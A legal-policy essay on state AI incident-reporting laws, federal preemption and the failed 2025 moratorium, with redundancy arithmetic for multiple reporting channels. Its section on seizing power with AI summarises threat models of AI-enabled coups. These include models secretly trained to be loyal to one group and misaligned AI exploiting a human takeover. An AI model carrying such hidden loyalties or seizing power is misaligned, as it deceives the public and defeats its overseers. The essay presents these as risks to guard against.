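# State AI Reporting Laws and Federal Preemption as a Check on the National Government

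## Reporting duties, preemption and what it means for an executive to side with developers

California, New York and Illinois require the developers of the most capable AI models to report specified incidents or risk assessments to state officials. These reporting duties apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. Since 2025 the White House and parts of Congress have tried to override such laws through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The dispute is partly about cost and uniformity, but it also raises the constitutional question of how much state reporting powers protect the public if the president and the federal agencies take the developer's side.

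In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer finds in pre-release tests that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, and that the safeguards against this fail. The company tells a federal agency, but officials there want the model released on schedule and let the company know that they would rather hear no more about it. However, a state law has required the company to send the same report to a state emergency office, so an official who does not work for the president also has it.

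### What a report can and cannot do

The official now knows something she could hardly have found out herself, since outsiders rarely see a developer's internal tests. She also has a dated record. If the pathogen later appears, neither the company nor the federal agency can plausibly claim that nobody knew, and a court or legislative committee can request the record. She can also pass the matter to people with stronger powers, such as a state attorney general who can investigate, a governor who can call members of Congress, or a health department that can warn hospitals. If the statute penalizes missing or false reports, the state can act against the company for that violation, even without authority over the model.

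A reporting duty does not by itself give officials the power to inspect, halt or recall a model; another law has to supply that. It also cannot reveal problems that the developer missed or chose to describe as minor. If the law makes reports confidential, an official may know of a danger but be unable to tell the public. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by the research organisation Forethought on how small groups could use AI to seize power, recommends that developers share information about what their models can do and that governments build technical capacity in both the executive and the legislature. The information is of little use to officials who cannot understand it. For example, an emergency office where nobody can judge a claim about pathogens gains little from a report beyond a record of it.

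### Three ways for an executive to side with a developer

An "aligned executive" here means a president and federal agencies that share a developer's interest in concealing or permitting what a report would reveal. This sense of "aligned" is unrelated to the alignment of AI models, which concerns whether a model behaves as people intend. The definition covers situations that vary greatly in seriousness.

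In the mildest sense of siding with developers, the executive and the developers share a policy preference. Both believe that light regulation serves the country, and say so in public. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, reports that President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 declares a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, quoted Trump saying "We have to be unified" and his AI adviser David Sacks promising to push back on "the most onerous examples of state regulations". An executive of this sort may permit risks that a stricter one would not, without wanting to hide them. The administration's record on catastrophic risk is mixed. A leaked draft of the order dismissed it as a "purely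 speculative suspicion", but the signed version dropped that passage, and Bullock notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had seemed to take such risks quite seriously.

An executive may also side with a developer because both benefit commercially or politically. An agency may depend on a developer's model while the developer depends on the agency's contract, or a president may want announcements of new investment before an election while the company wants a friendly regulator. Neither side need intend harm, but an alarming report would hurt both, so both benefit from silence. Contracts, payments, shareholdings and private messages might prove such an arrangement, but speeches about innovation do not.

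Joint abuse of power occurs when officials and developers use AI together to gain or keep power unlawfully, and conceal it. Forethought argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to stage a coup, including in an established democracy. It considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. This is an assessment of what could happen, not a finding about any sitting government.

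The order of December 2025 suggests that the executive and AI developers share a policy preference, but it is weak evidence that they are abusing power together. A government that sincerely thought state AI laws wasteful would issue an order much like it, and so might a government with something to hide. Supporting a charge of joint abuse would require evidence that an honest deregulator would be unlikely to produce, such as an instruction to suppress a particular report.

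The cases also differ in what a report to a state can achieve. Federal officials who merely prefer light regulation may change their minds when they learn that a state has the same alarming test results. When officials and the developer both benefit from silence, a second recipient makes it riskier for them to stay silent. The reporting duty is weakest against joint abuse because it relies on the developer's own account, and a developer that conspires with federal officials has a strong reason to send the state a false report or none.

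### How federal law displaces state law

Federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. The clause settles conflicts between state and federal law but gives Congress no additional power. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the U.S. Supreme Court called it "a rule of decision" and set two conditions for preemption. Congress must be using a power that the Constitution gives it elsewhere, and the federal law must regulate private actors, not the states. In every kind of preemption, Congress restricts private actors or gives them rights, a state law conflicts with those restrictions or rights, and the federal law prevails.

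Express preemption occurs when Congress explicitly overrides state law in the text of a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from enforcing any law "relating to rates, routes, or services" of the airlines it covered. A similar clause for AI might bar states from requiring developers to report safety incidents.

Conflict preemption can apply even when Congress has not mentioned state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into impossibility, where a company cannot obey both laws, and obstacle preemption, where the state law frustrates Congress's aims. *Murphy* gives generic drugs as an example of impossibility. Federal law forbade manufacturers to alter an approved label, while one state's tort law in effect required them to add warnings, so federal law preempted the state law. Unless federal law forbade the disclosure, state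 reporting duties would seldom create an impossibility, because a company can send the same document to two offices. Obstacle preemption is a more promising argument for opponents of the state laws, because it can apply to a state law that upsets a uniform national system, provided Congress has created one.

Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so comprehensive that it leaves states no room to add to it. Nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals are two such fields, and registration is the closer parallel to AI reporting. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress had ruled out any state registration scheme, even one that ran parallel to the federal one. In effect, federal law gave people a right to be free of any registration duty except the federal one. If Congress ever occupied the field of AI reporting, a state that wanted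 to receive the same report as Washington would face the same problem, because field preemption bars state rules that duplicate federal ones as well as those that contradict them.

Courts have sometimes limited these doctrines with a presumption against preemption, under which a federal statute does not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless Congress clearly meant it to. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently and suggested in 2016 that it does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly to read that suggestion. The presumption would therefore offer a state reporting law only weak protection, especially against an explicit ban. Even when a statute has an express clause, courts may still find that it implicitly preempts state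 laws the clause does not cover.

How much of a state reporting law survives preemption depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law nonprofit, gives as an example of floor preemption the Clean Water Act, which displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and leaves stricter ones in force. According to a Duke University guide (2022), drafters get this result by combining an express preemption clause with a savings clause for stricter state requirements. Ceiling preemption forbids states to require more than the federal rule does. Suppose a federal statute required developers to report an incident to a federal agency within thirty days. A state could keep a ten-day deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling, and if the ceiling also covered who receives the report, the state would stop getting it. Even under a floor,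 it may be unclear whether a report to a second government is "stricter" or merely additional. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists a related open question about a floor proposed for a House bill, which is who decides that a state law is "more protective."

There is a serious case for one national rule. A Congressional Research Service primer cites two common arguments for broad preemption: uniform regulation has benefits, and expertise is concentrated in federal agencies. A developer sells the same model in every state, and having to meet several definitions of an incident and several deadlines could take effort away from dealing with the incident. Federal agencies also have intelligence and weapons specialists whom no state emergency office can match. Opponents answer that states can experiment, that their officials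 are closer to voters, and that state common law fills gaps in federal rules. The law professor Roderick Hills, quoted in the primer, adds that state regulation makes Congress "a more honest and democratically accountable regulator". People who argue for uniformity usually assume that the federal regulator wants the information. Reporting to several recipients guards against the possibility that it does not, because several are harder to silence than one.

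### Why an executive order is not enough

All these forms of preemption rest on federal law, and an executive order addressed to federal officials is not law in that sense. Bullock explains that a president generally cannot preempt state law by decree and that the December 2025 order does not claim to. Such an order can announce policy and direct officials to take steps that might later lead to preemption, such as bringing lawsuits, withholding grants or drafting rules. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that state laws must be consistent with the Constitution and federal statutes, whatever the White House directs, and that the order gives the Justice Department and other agencies no new legal powers. To challenge a state law in court, the federal government needs a legal ground other than the order.

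Federal regulations are the main complication, because an agency rule can preempt state law just as a statute can. An executive that sides with developers therefore has a way to preempt state law without a new vote in Congress. But an agency can use only the authority Congress has given it, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that Congress has enacted no comprehensive framework for AI. That was still true in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported that the main attempts to override state AI laws over the preceding year had come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute.

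### What Washington cannot order state officials to do

The anti-commandeering rule also limits federal power. Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) traces the rule to *New York v. United States* (1992), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress could not make state and local police carry out background checks on handgun buyers.

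*Murphy* extended the rule to prohibitions. A federal statute barred most states from authorising sports betting, and its defenders argued that it only told states what not to do. The U.S. Supreme Court called the distinction between commands and prohibitions "empty". It said Congress had issued a direct order to state legislatures, as if federal officers sat in the chamber with authority to stop a vote.

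The text of the airline law also forbids states to act, but the law is valid because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to set their fares and routes free of state rules. The betting statute gave private companies no such right. By the same reasoning, a federal ban on state AI laws would probably count as preemption, whatever its wording, if a court could read it as giving developers a right to operate free of state requirements. A ban that only told state legislatures not to regulate would be much harder to defend.

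Under the rule, the federal government cannot order the official in the hypothetical to ignore the report, close her office, or administer a federal reporting program in place of the state's. She may still stop receiving reports, because Congress can remove the developer's duty to report. The developer is a private actor, so Congress can do this without ordering the state to do anything.

There are other gaps. Congress can attach conditions to federal money. *Printz* left undecided whether Congress may require states simply to hand over information, which would matter if federal officials demanded copies of what developers had told a state. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld federal limits on disclosing drivers' personal data because the limits applied to states and private parties alike. The same reasoning might allow a federal secrecy rule to keep a state from publishing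 a report, if the rule covered everyone who held sensitive model information. No court has ruled on such a law for AI.

### Levels of government and branches of government

James Madison, whom the U.S. Supreme Court quotes in *Printz*, described a "double security" that comes from dividing the people's power first between the state and federal governments, and then among separate departments within each. A state reporting law belongs to the first division, while Congress and the federal courts belong to the second. People often conflate the two when they speak of "checks" on a president.

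The branches check one another within a single government. If a federal agency suppresses a report, Congress can hold hearings, demand documents, withhold funding or pass a statute, and a court can rule once someone with standing sues. But lawmakers and judges may never learn that the report exists, and the president's party may control both houses of Congress. An election can end that control, and Democrats will take over the House in January 2027.

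State officials work outside the federal government, so the president cannot dismiss them. They answer to their own governor and voters, and a reporting law gives them information that no one in Washington has to release. But a governor may also side with developers, either because the governor belongs to the president's party or because he or she values a large developer's jobs and taxes as much as the White House does.

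The states' check also depends on the other two federal branches. Federal courts ultimately decide whether federal law displaces a state's reporting law, and Congress can end the reports by limiting what states may require of developers. An executive that sides with developers can act alone to sue states, use grants as leverage and press agencies to write rules within their existing powers. If a majority in Congress supports it, the executive can free developers from the reporting duty altogether. The anti-commandeering rule would still protect the state office that receives the reports, but no developer would have to report to it.

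## The argument for reporting to more than one government

The case for sending a developer's report to a state as well as to Washington rests on an argument much older than AI. James Madison made the constitutional version in 1788, in newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Since the 1960s, political scientists have made a similar argument using the mathematics of reliability engineering, which also makes it easy to see when the argument fails.

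### Madison's rival governments

In *The Federalist 51*, Madison assumed that written limits on power had proved inadequate, and he looked for people with a selfish reason to enforce them. He wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," meaning that an official needs both the legal means to resist another official's overreach and "personal motives" for using them.

He was strict about what makes one official independent of another. Ideally, the people would choose the members of each branch "through channels, having no communication whatever with one another", and no branch would control another's pay. He allowed exceptions, such as judges, whose permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

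Madison wrote these conditions for the branches of one government, but they are also a good test for a state office. The official who receives the pathogen report in the hypothetical meets most of them. She owes her job to a governor elected by the state's voters, and her salary comes mostly from the state's budget, although state emergency offices also depend on federal grants. Her governor's motive is less certain. A governor from the opposing party could win national attention by exposing a report that the White House wanted to suppress, but a governor who sides with the developer lacks that motive.

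Madison's *Federalist No. 46* describes how states could resist federal overreach. Citizens could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, the governor could show displeasure, and the legislature could pass laws to obstruct it. In a large state these would be "very serious impediments", and if several neighbouring states agreed, the federal government would hardly want to face them. Madison expected an ambitious encroachment to alarm every state, leading the states to write to one another and plan their resistance together.

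This prediction assumes that the states share an interest in resisting the federal government and can see what it is doing. Madison wrote before there were national parties, and a governor today may feel closer to a president of the same party than to the governor of a neighboring state. Secrecy is the larger problem for AI. Everyone would notice a federal army marching on a state capital, but nobody outside the conversation would notice a federal official asking a developer to stop sending test results. A reporting duty is meant to provide the warning that Madison could take for granted.

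*The Theory and Practice of Contestatory Federalism* (Gardner, 2018) examines how regional governments resist national ones in nine countries. Gardner interviewed more than fifty scholars and officials in eight of them and relied mainly on his own expertise for the United States. He found that regional governments did assert themselves against national power, as Madison had predicted, but that Madison never explained how the contest was supposed to work. Their methods ranged from lobbying and withholding cooperation to open defiance, and they had invented many of them outside the constitutional scheme. Gardner therefore doubts that such rivalry keeps a constitution stable and thinks it may destabilize it.

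A state reporting law is at the mild end of that range because the legislature is using its ordinary power over companies. A state official who published a report that federal officials had declared secret would be much closer to the other end. Supporters of state reporting need to say how far they want a state to go once it has the information.

### States as a check on the federal executive

In Madison's design, the states and the federal government handled separate matters. Young (2025), in *States in the Separation of Powers*, says that this arrangement officially ended in 1937, when the Supreme Court accepted broad national power over the economy. State and federal agencies now jointly administer programs and laws such as Medicaid and the Clean Air Act. Young argues that because of this overlap, the states' independence depends heavily on the checks within the federal government that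 make national law difficult to pass. He also stresses that states differ from federal agencies and interest groups because they are governments with their own voters and democratic legitimacy.

Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009) argue in *Uncooperative Federalism* that joint programs give states a new way to resist, which they call "the power of the servant". A federal government that relies on state officials to carry out its policies has to put up with some disobedience from them. Their examples include states that declined to enforce parts of the Patriot Act, the 2001 anti-terrorism law, that they considered unconstitutional. Other states have used their role in environmental programs to push federal regulators into new positions. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken conclude that courts should limit preemption. They also think courts should be more willing to let Congress commandeer state officials,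 because states drafted into a federal program can dissent from inside it.

Bulman-Pozen (2012), in *Federalism as a safeguard of the separation of powers*, applies the idea to the president. When Congress gives states a part in administering a statute, a state that disagrees with the executive can argue that it is following what Congress wrote. The executive then has to defend its position under the statute, and the state may enlist the courts or Congress. Party rivalry helps, in her view, because it gives states run by the other party a reason to look for such disagreements.

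The state AI laws fit this theory badly. They rest on the states' own authority, and no federal agency needs a state emergency office to run its AI policy, so states have no cooperation to withhold. There is also no comprehensive federal AI statute that a state could accuse the president of disregarding. The theory is more useful as advice to Congress. If a federal reporting law also required developers to send each report to interested states, those states would act as Congress's agents, and an executive that wanted to stop the reports would have to justify doing so under the statute. Such a law need not commandeer the states, because its requirements would apply to developers.

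Bulman-Pozen and Gerken say they focus on the benefits of state resistance because others have already described its costs. They do not claim that it is always desirable. Some of their critics favour strong states. According to a 2014 commentary from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, defenders of state sovereignty have long thought that "cooperative federalism" disguises the growth of federal power. On this view, a state that can resist only from inside a federal program has already lost its independence. Young quotes a similar complaint from 1950 by the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin. If the critics are right, the state AI laws benefit from not depending on any federal program, although this also gives them less leverage.

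Another difficulty is that states disagree about what needs protecting. The States Forum's *Firebreak Federalism* suggests that states may be a more meaningful safeguard than the federal branches when one political group controls Washington. An introduction to an excerpt from the article, by Harrison Stark, concedes that some states, like the federal government, may be trying to diminish rights. Gale and West (2025), in *The war over federalism*, observe that states once expected to follow their own ideologies at home, but that attempts to impose preferences across state lines are now common. Opponents of California's AI law can say that it imposes the state's preferences on others, since a company builds one model for the whole country. That objection is weaker against a duty to report than against a rule about how to build the model, because people in other states still get the same product.

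### Duplication as insurance

Constitutional scholars mostly ask whether officials have the power and the motive to resist, whereas redundancy theory deals with how likely it is that every safeguard fails at once.

The political scientist Martin Landau brought the question into the study of government in 1969 with *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Administrative reformers of the time thought it wasteful for two agencies to do the same job and wanted to merge them. Landau replied that engineers duplicate parts on purpose, because a reliable machine can be built from unreliable parts if a spare takes over when one breaks. If a government has only one agency for a task, nothing takes over when that agency fails. He saw the American Constitution, with its two levels of government and two chambers of Congress, as a redundant design.

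Suppose that an aligned executive has closed the federal channel and that three state offices remain. A channel "fails" if the office never gets an accurate report, or gets one and does nothing useful with it. Suppose each fails with probability 0.4. These numbers and all those below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such offices fail. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the chance of missing a danger falls from two in five with one office to about one in sixteen with three.

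How much a second channel helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Jonathan Bendor, who developed Landau's idea in *Parallel Systems* (1985) and applied it to public transport agencies, showed that redundancy can help even without full independence. The probability that two channels both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. Two channels are therefore more reliable than one unless the second is certain to fail whenever the first does. Bendor also treated duplicate agencies as organisations that respond to each other, unlike spare brakes, which work the same way whatever the other brakes do.

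Independence still matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that disables all three offices, and that otherwise each office fails separately with probability 0.2. Each office's chance of failure is still 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, but the probability that all three fail is now 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³ = 0.256, four times the earlier figure.

| Number of offices | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common cause of 0.25 |
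|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.256 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.250 |

In the last column, adding a second office lowers the chance of total failure from 0.4 to 0.28. A third lowers it by only another 0.024, and no number of further offices can bring it below 0.25. Even if fifty states passed reporting laws, a quarter of the dangers would still go unnoticed.

Making the common cause less likely would help far more than adding a fourth office. Halving its probability to 0.125, with each office's separate failure rate still at 0.2, lowers the figure for three offices to 0.132. Adding a fourth office without changing the common cause would lower it only to about 0.251. On these assumptions, a legislature that wanted a better warning system should look for whatever could silence all the existing offices before it copied another state's law.

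### What could silence every state at once

State reporting laws have at least four candidates for a common cause.

The most basic weakness of this argument is that the same developer writes every report, so every state receives the same mistakes. Officials in different states may catch different errors of reasoning, but none of them can recover a result that the developer left out. Reporting to more governments helps if one of them ignores the report, but not if the developer falsifies it. To guard against falsification, a state needs another source, such as an employee who can go to officials directly or an outside auditor with access to the company's tests.

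A state that copies another state's definition of a reportable incident also copies any gaps in it. The California, New York and Illinois laws overlap a good deal, so an incident just outside their shared wording may legally go unreported everywhere. But different definitions make compliance more expensive, which is one of the main arguments for a national rule, so the more states vary their wording, the stronger the case for preemption becomes. As a compromise, states could share a form and a deadline but ask some different questions.

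Congress could also end every state's reporting duty with one preemption statute. This would be the most complete of the four failures but also the most visible, because the bill would have to pass both chambers, and legislators, journalists and state officials could read it beforehand. A statute passed in response to one embarrassing report would draw attention to that report.

A classification order could keep test results from states while attracting less attention. The executive branch decides what counts as a national security secret, and state officials without federal clearance cannot see classified material. Under the classification rules that President Obama set in 2009, the government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A developer's private test results do not obviously qualify, but results from a test run jointly with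 a federal laboratory, or from work under a defence contract, might. Information about nuclear weapons design has its own secrecy statute. Developers are most likely to want federal specialists for the most alarming tests, so an executive that sided with a developer might have a plausible claim to secrecy in the most important cases.

How likely these causes are to occur together depends partly on who controls them. The developer controls the contents of the report, state legislators control the definitions, Congress controls preemption and the president controls classification. If the president and the developer are aligned, two of the causes become more likely at once, because the developer can slant the report while federal officials classify the supporting data. An estimate of the common cause made in normal times would therefore be too low for the situation the state channel is supposed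 to guard against.

### How extra offices can make things worse

In the arithmetic so far, adding an office changes nothing else. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies accidents with nuclear weapons, challenged this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that adding guards at nuclear sites, which seemed a natural response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, could make the sites less secure. Besides failing together, safeguards can lead people to shirk and take greater risks.

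One of his worries was that a guard added to stop thieves might be an insider who helps them. Similarly, each additional state office that receives details about a dangerous pathogen could leak them. If each office has a 5 percent chance of a serious leak, three independent offices have about a 14 percent chance of at least one. Federal officials may therefore have an honest reason to want fewer recipients, even if that also suits a developer. States can reduce the risk by requiring a description of the danger and of the failed safeguards without the technical instructions.

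Shirking occurs when people do less because they believe someone else is doing the job. A small emergency office may assume that a better-staffed office in another state has read the same report and would have raised any problem. If inattention raises each office's separate failure rate from 0.2 to 0.6, all three fail with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6³, or 0.412, which is slightly worse than one attentive office at 0.4. Competition can make offices more attentive, especially if a governor would be embarrassed to learn that another state had noticed the problem first. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether anyone checks afterwards which offices read each report. Requiring each office to record its own assessment of every serious report would make shirking easier to detect.

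Sagan also argues that people who feel protected take more risk. A developer might release a model sooner because three states have seen its tests without objecting, even though none of them has the authority to approve it. Legislators might decide that a state with a reporting law does not need the power to halt a release. In the example with a common cause, going from one office to three cuts the share of missed dangers from 0.4 to 0.256. If false confidence led developers to release dangerous models 56 percent more often, that gain would disappear.

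None of this refutes Landau and Bendor, because each effect could turn out to be small when measured. But it does mean that supporters of state reporting have to design offices that behave differently from one another. A second office with its own experts and contacts among a developer's employees is probably more useful than five offices that file away the same document.

### Seizing power with AI

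The strongest reason for wanting recipients outside the federal government is that officials and developers might abuse power together. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how this might happen in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they may refuse. If AI systems can do this work, a leader no longer needs their consent.

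Madison relied on the same need for people when he argued that a federal tyranny could not win by force. He estimated that the country could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that the states could field nearly half a million armed citizens against it. The comparison was out of date long before AI, but the idea behind it, that a few cannot rule against the many because they need too much help, has lasted. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI may remove that need.

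They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person. A small group, such as the leadership of an AI company, could have sole access to systems that surpass the best human experts at cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy. And someone with access to a model's training could make it secretly loyal to a person or group, while it behaved normally for ordinary users. Armed forces might then adopt the model without knowing about this loyalty. If AI systems help to build their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass the loyalty on to them.

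Their remedies spread knowledge and access more widely. They want several independent parties to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group has sole use of them, and they want governments to obtain AI from more than one developer. They want outsiders to examine models for hidden loyalties. They also propose technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, but this keeps oversight inside the national government, where one party may control both branches.

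State reporting would help much more with the danger of exclusive access than with that of a secret loyalty. A state could learn from a report that a company had built a system with exceptional abilities and kept it for internal use. But an executive who ordered a secret loyalty would be unlikely to report it, and the staff who wrote the safety report might not know it existed. An engineer who found signs of tampering could tell a state official, but only if the law gave her a way to do so and protected her job.

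A sceptic can accept that such a coup is possible and still doubt that it is near. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, with institutions adapting along the way. They were not answering the coup report, but if they are right, governments will have time to notice that machines are replacing soldiers and officials. However, a coup requires AI in only a few places, such as a military command or one company's computers, and a government that wants it there can move faster than the economy as a whole.

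A commenter under the Alignment Forum post about the Forethought report replied more directly to the question of how a human takeover would affect the chance of an AI takeover. The commenter thought that a person attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems, meaning systems with aims their makers did not intend, to seize power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily have people watch over it, because most people would oppose the plan.

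This argument is speculative, but it gives a state another reason to care about reports that seem to concern only technical failures. A company that stops letting most of its safety staff examine its strongest model may be careless, or it may be hiding what the model is for. In both cases, it has excluded the people who would have written an honest report.

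## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and its defeat

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required the developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Four months later, the House of Representatives voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. If the Senate had agreed, a developer could have withheld an alarming test result from both state and federal governments at little legal risk.

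### Reports to Washington under Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. In Section 4.2, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

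A company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from intruders. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how it protected them. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behavior. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the order required results on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

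The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the state laws now use, and to models trained mainly on biological sequences if they used more than 10^23 operations. It covered planned training as well as finished models, so officials could learn of a project before the model existed.

The order relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information about whether American industry can support the national defense. To carry out the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule and published it for comment in the Federal Register (2024).

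Under the proposed rule, a company would email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The company would then have thirty days to answer BIS's questions, fourteen days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to provide any clarification BIS requested. A company that stopped training large models would have to keep confirming this for seven quarters. BIS estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For fifteen companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for firms able to afford such training runs.

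BIS had to connect its questions to defense, because the statute is about industrial supply. It argued that the armed forces could not rely on a model in a weapon or a cyberdefense system without knowing how the developer had tested it, and that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies using similar models. This was a broad reading of the statute, and a company could have challenged it in court.

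The same statute barred officials from publishing or disclosing the answers unless the president determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defense. So a state official who wanted to see a developer's red-team results would have needed the president to make that determination.

The rule was still a proposal when Trump took office. His *Executive Order 14148* (2025), signed on January 20, revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order, which is listed near the end without a separate explanation. Trump also told two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the rulemaking and the requirement to submit safety test results both halted that day.

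The revocation shows that a president can end a reporting duty based on an executive order by signing another order. It isn't evidence that Trump wanted to hide anything, since he had promised during his campaign to rescind Biden's order and did so publicly, along with dozens of orders on unrelated subjects. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could demand similar reports. But a developer that wanted the duty removed had to persuade only the president, who also controlled whether anyone outside the executive branch saw the reports. If Congress had put the duty in a statute of its own, ending it would have taken a vote in both chambers. When the administration returned to overseeing frontier models in 2026, it chose a voluntary scheme, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

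### The House ban

On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of the tax and spending bill that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the sixty votes it usually needs to end debate. The committee put the moratorium next to $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. IAPP considered this placement deliberate, since strict parliamentary rules limit new policy in reconciliation bills.

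For ten years after enactment, the House text would have barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the ban, reproduces the bill's definitions in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). They were broad enough to cover both a frontier model and a landlord's rent-setting software. An automated decision system was any computational process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that gave a score or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision.

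States could still have enforced some laws, mainly those that helped companies to deploy AI, such as a law that simplified permits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) also counts generally applicable laws among the exceptions, which treat AI like any other system doing a comparable job. However, the text joined these conditions with "and". Read literally, it exempted only laws that had the promotion of AI as their primary purpose and effect, imposed no special requirements on AI and charged no unreasonable fees. Few general laws have promoting AI as their main purpose, so states would have had to argue that such laws did not regulate AI in the first place.

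The other exception covered any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. IAPP reported that the House added this exception and the reference to interstate commerce shortly before the vote.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Members were voting on the whole package, including its tax cuts, so the result is weak evidence of how many wanted the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose yes vote the bill needed to pass, said in early June that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

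Most preemption statutes replace state rules with a federal one, but the House moratorium would have freed AI developers from state requirements for ten years without imposing any federal duty on them. Hung (2026), in a Georgetown law journal, sees the ban as a threat to "erase the space for any local voice" on AI. The text did not require Congress to write a national rule in that time, though a supporter could answer that Congress would have done so.

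### What the ban would have done to incident reporting

California, New York and Illinois had not yet enacted their reporting laws when Congress debated the moratorium. Suppose one of them had already required the developer in the pathogen example to tell an emergency office within fifteen days that its safeguards had failed, or face a civil fine.

The law could have remained on the books, because the ban applied to enforcing state laws and not to passing them, as Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. She thought it unlikely that legislatures would adopt laws they could not enforce. The emergency office could have continued to accept voluntary reports, but it could not have fined a company that refused to send them. A voluntary system works worst in the most important cases, because developers with embarrassing results have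 the strongest reason to withhold them.

The state might have argued in court that its law regulated a company's duty to inform officials rather than an AI model. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that the presumption against preemption might lead courts to read the ban narrowly. But that reading would still ban laws with AI as their direct subject, including a reporting law for frontier developers. The House text also named "documentation" among the requirements that states could not impose specifically on AI, which suggests that its drafters meant to cover paperwork as well as design rules. It did protect state laws that streamlined "reporting procedures" to encourage AI adoption, so a state could have relaxed a reporting duty more safely than it could have enforced one.

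Because the moratorium exempted criminal penalties, a state determined to get developers' reports could still have made it a crime to withhold them. Such a law would have been harder to pass and to use than one backed by civil fines. Prosecutors would have had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and engineers who feared prosecution might have become less willing to talk to officials informally.

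States might also have relied on older laws. Kelley Drye (2025), a law firm that follows state attorneys general, expected them to keep applying their unfair and deceptive practices laws to AI companies whether or not the moratorium passed. An attorney general could use such a law against a developer that falsely advertised its model as safe. But the law would not give the attorney general a dated report from the developer, so someone else would first have to discover that the claim was false.

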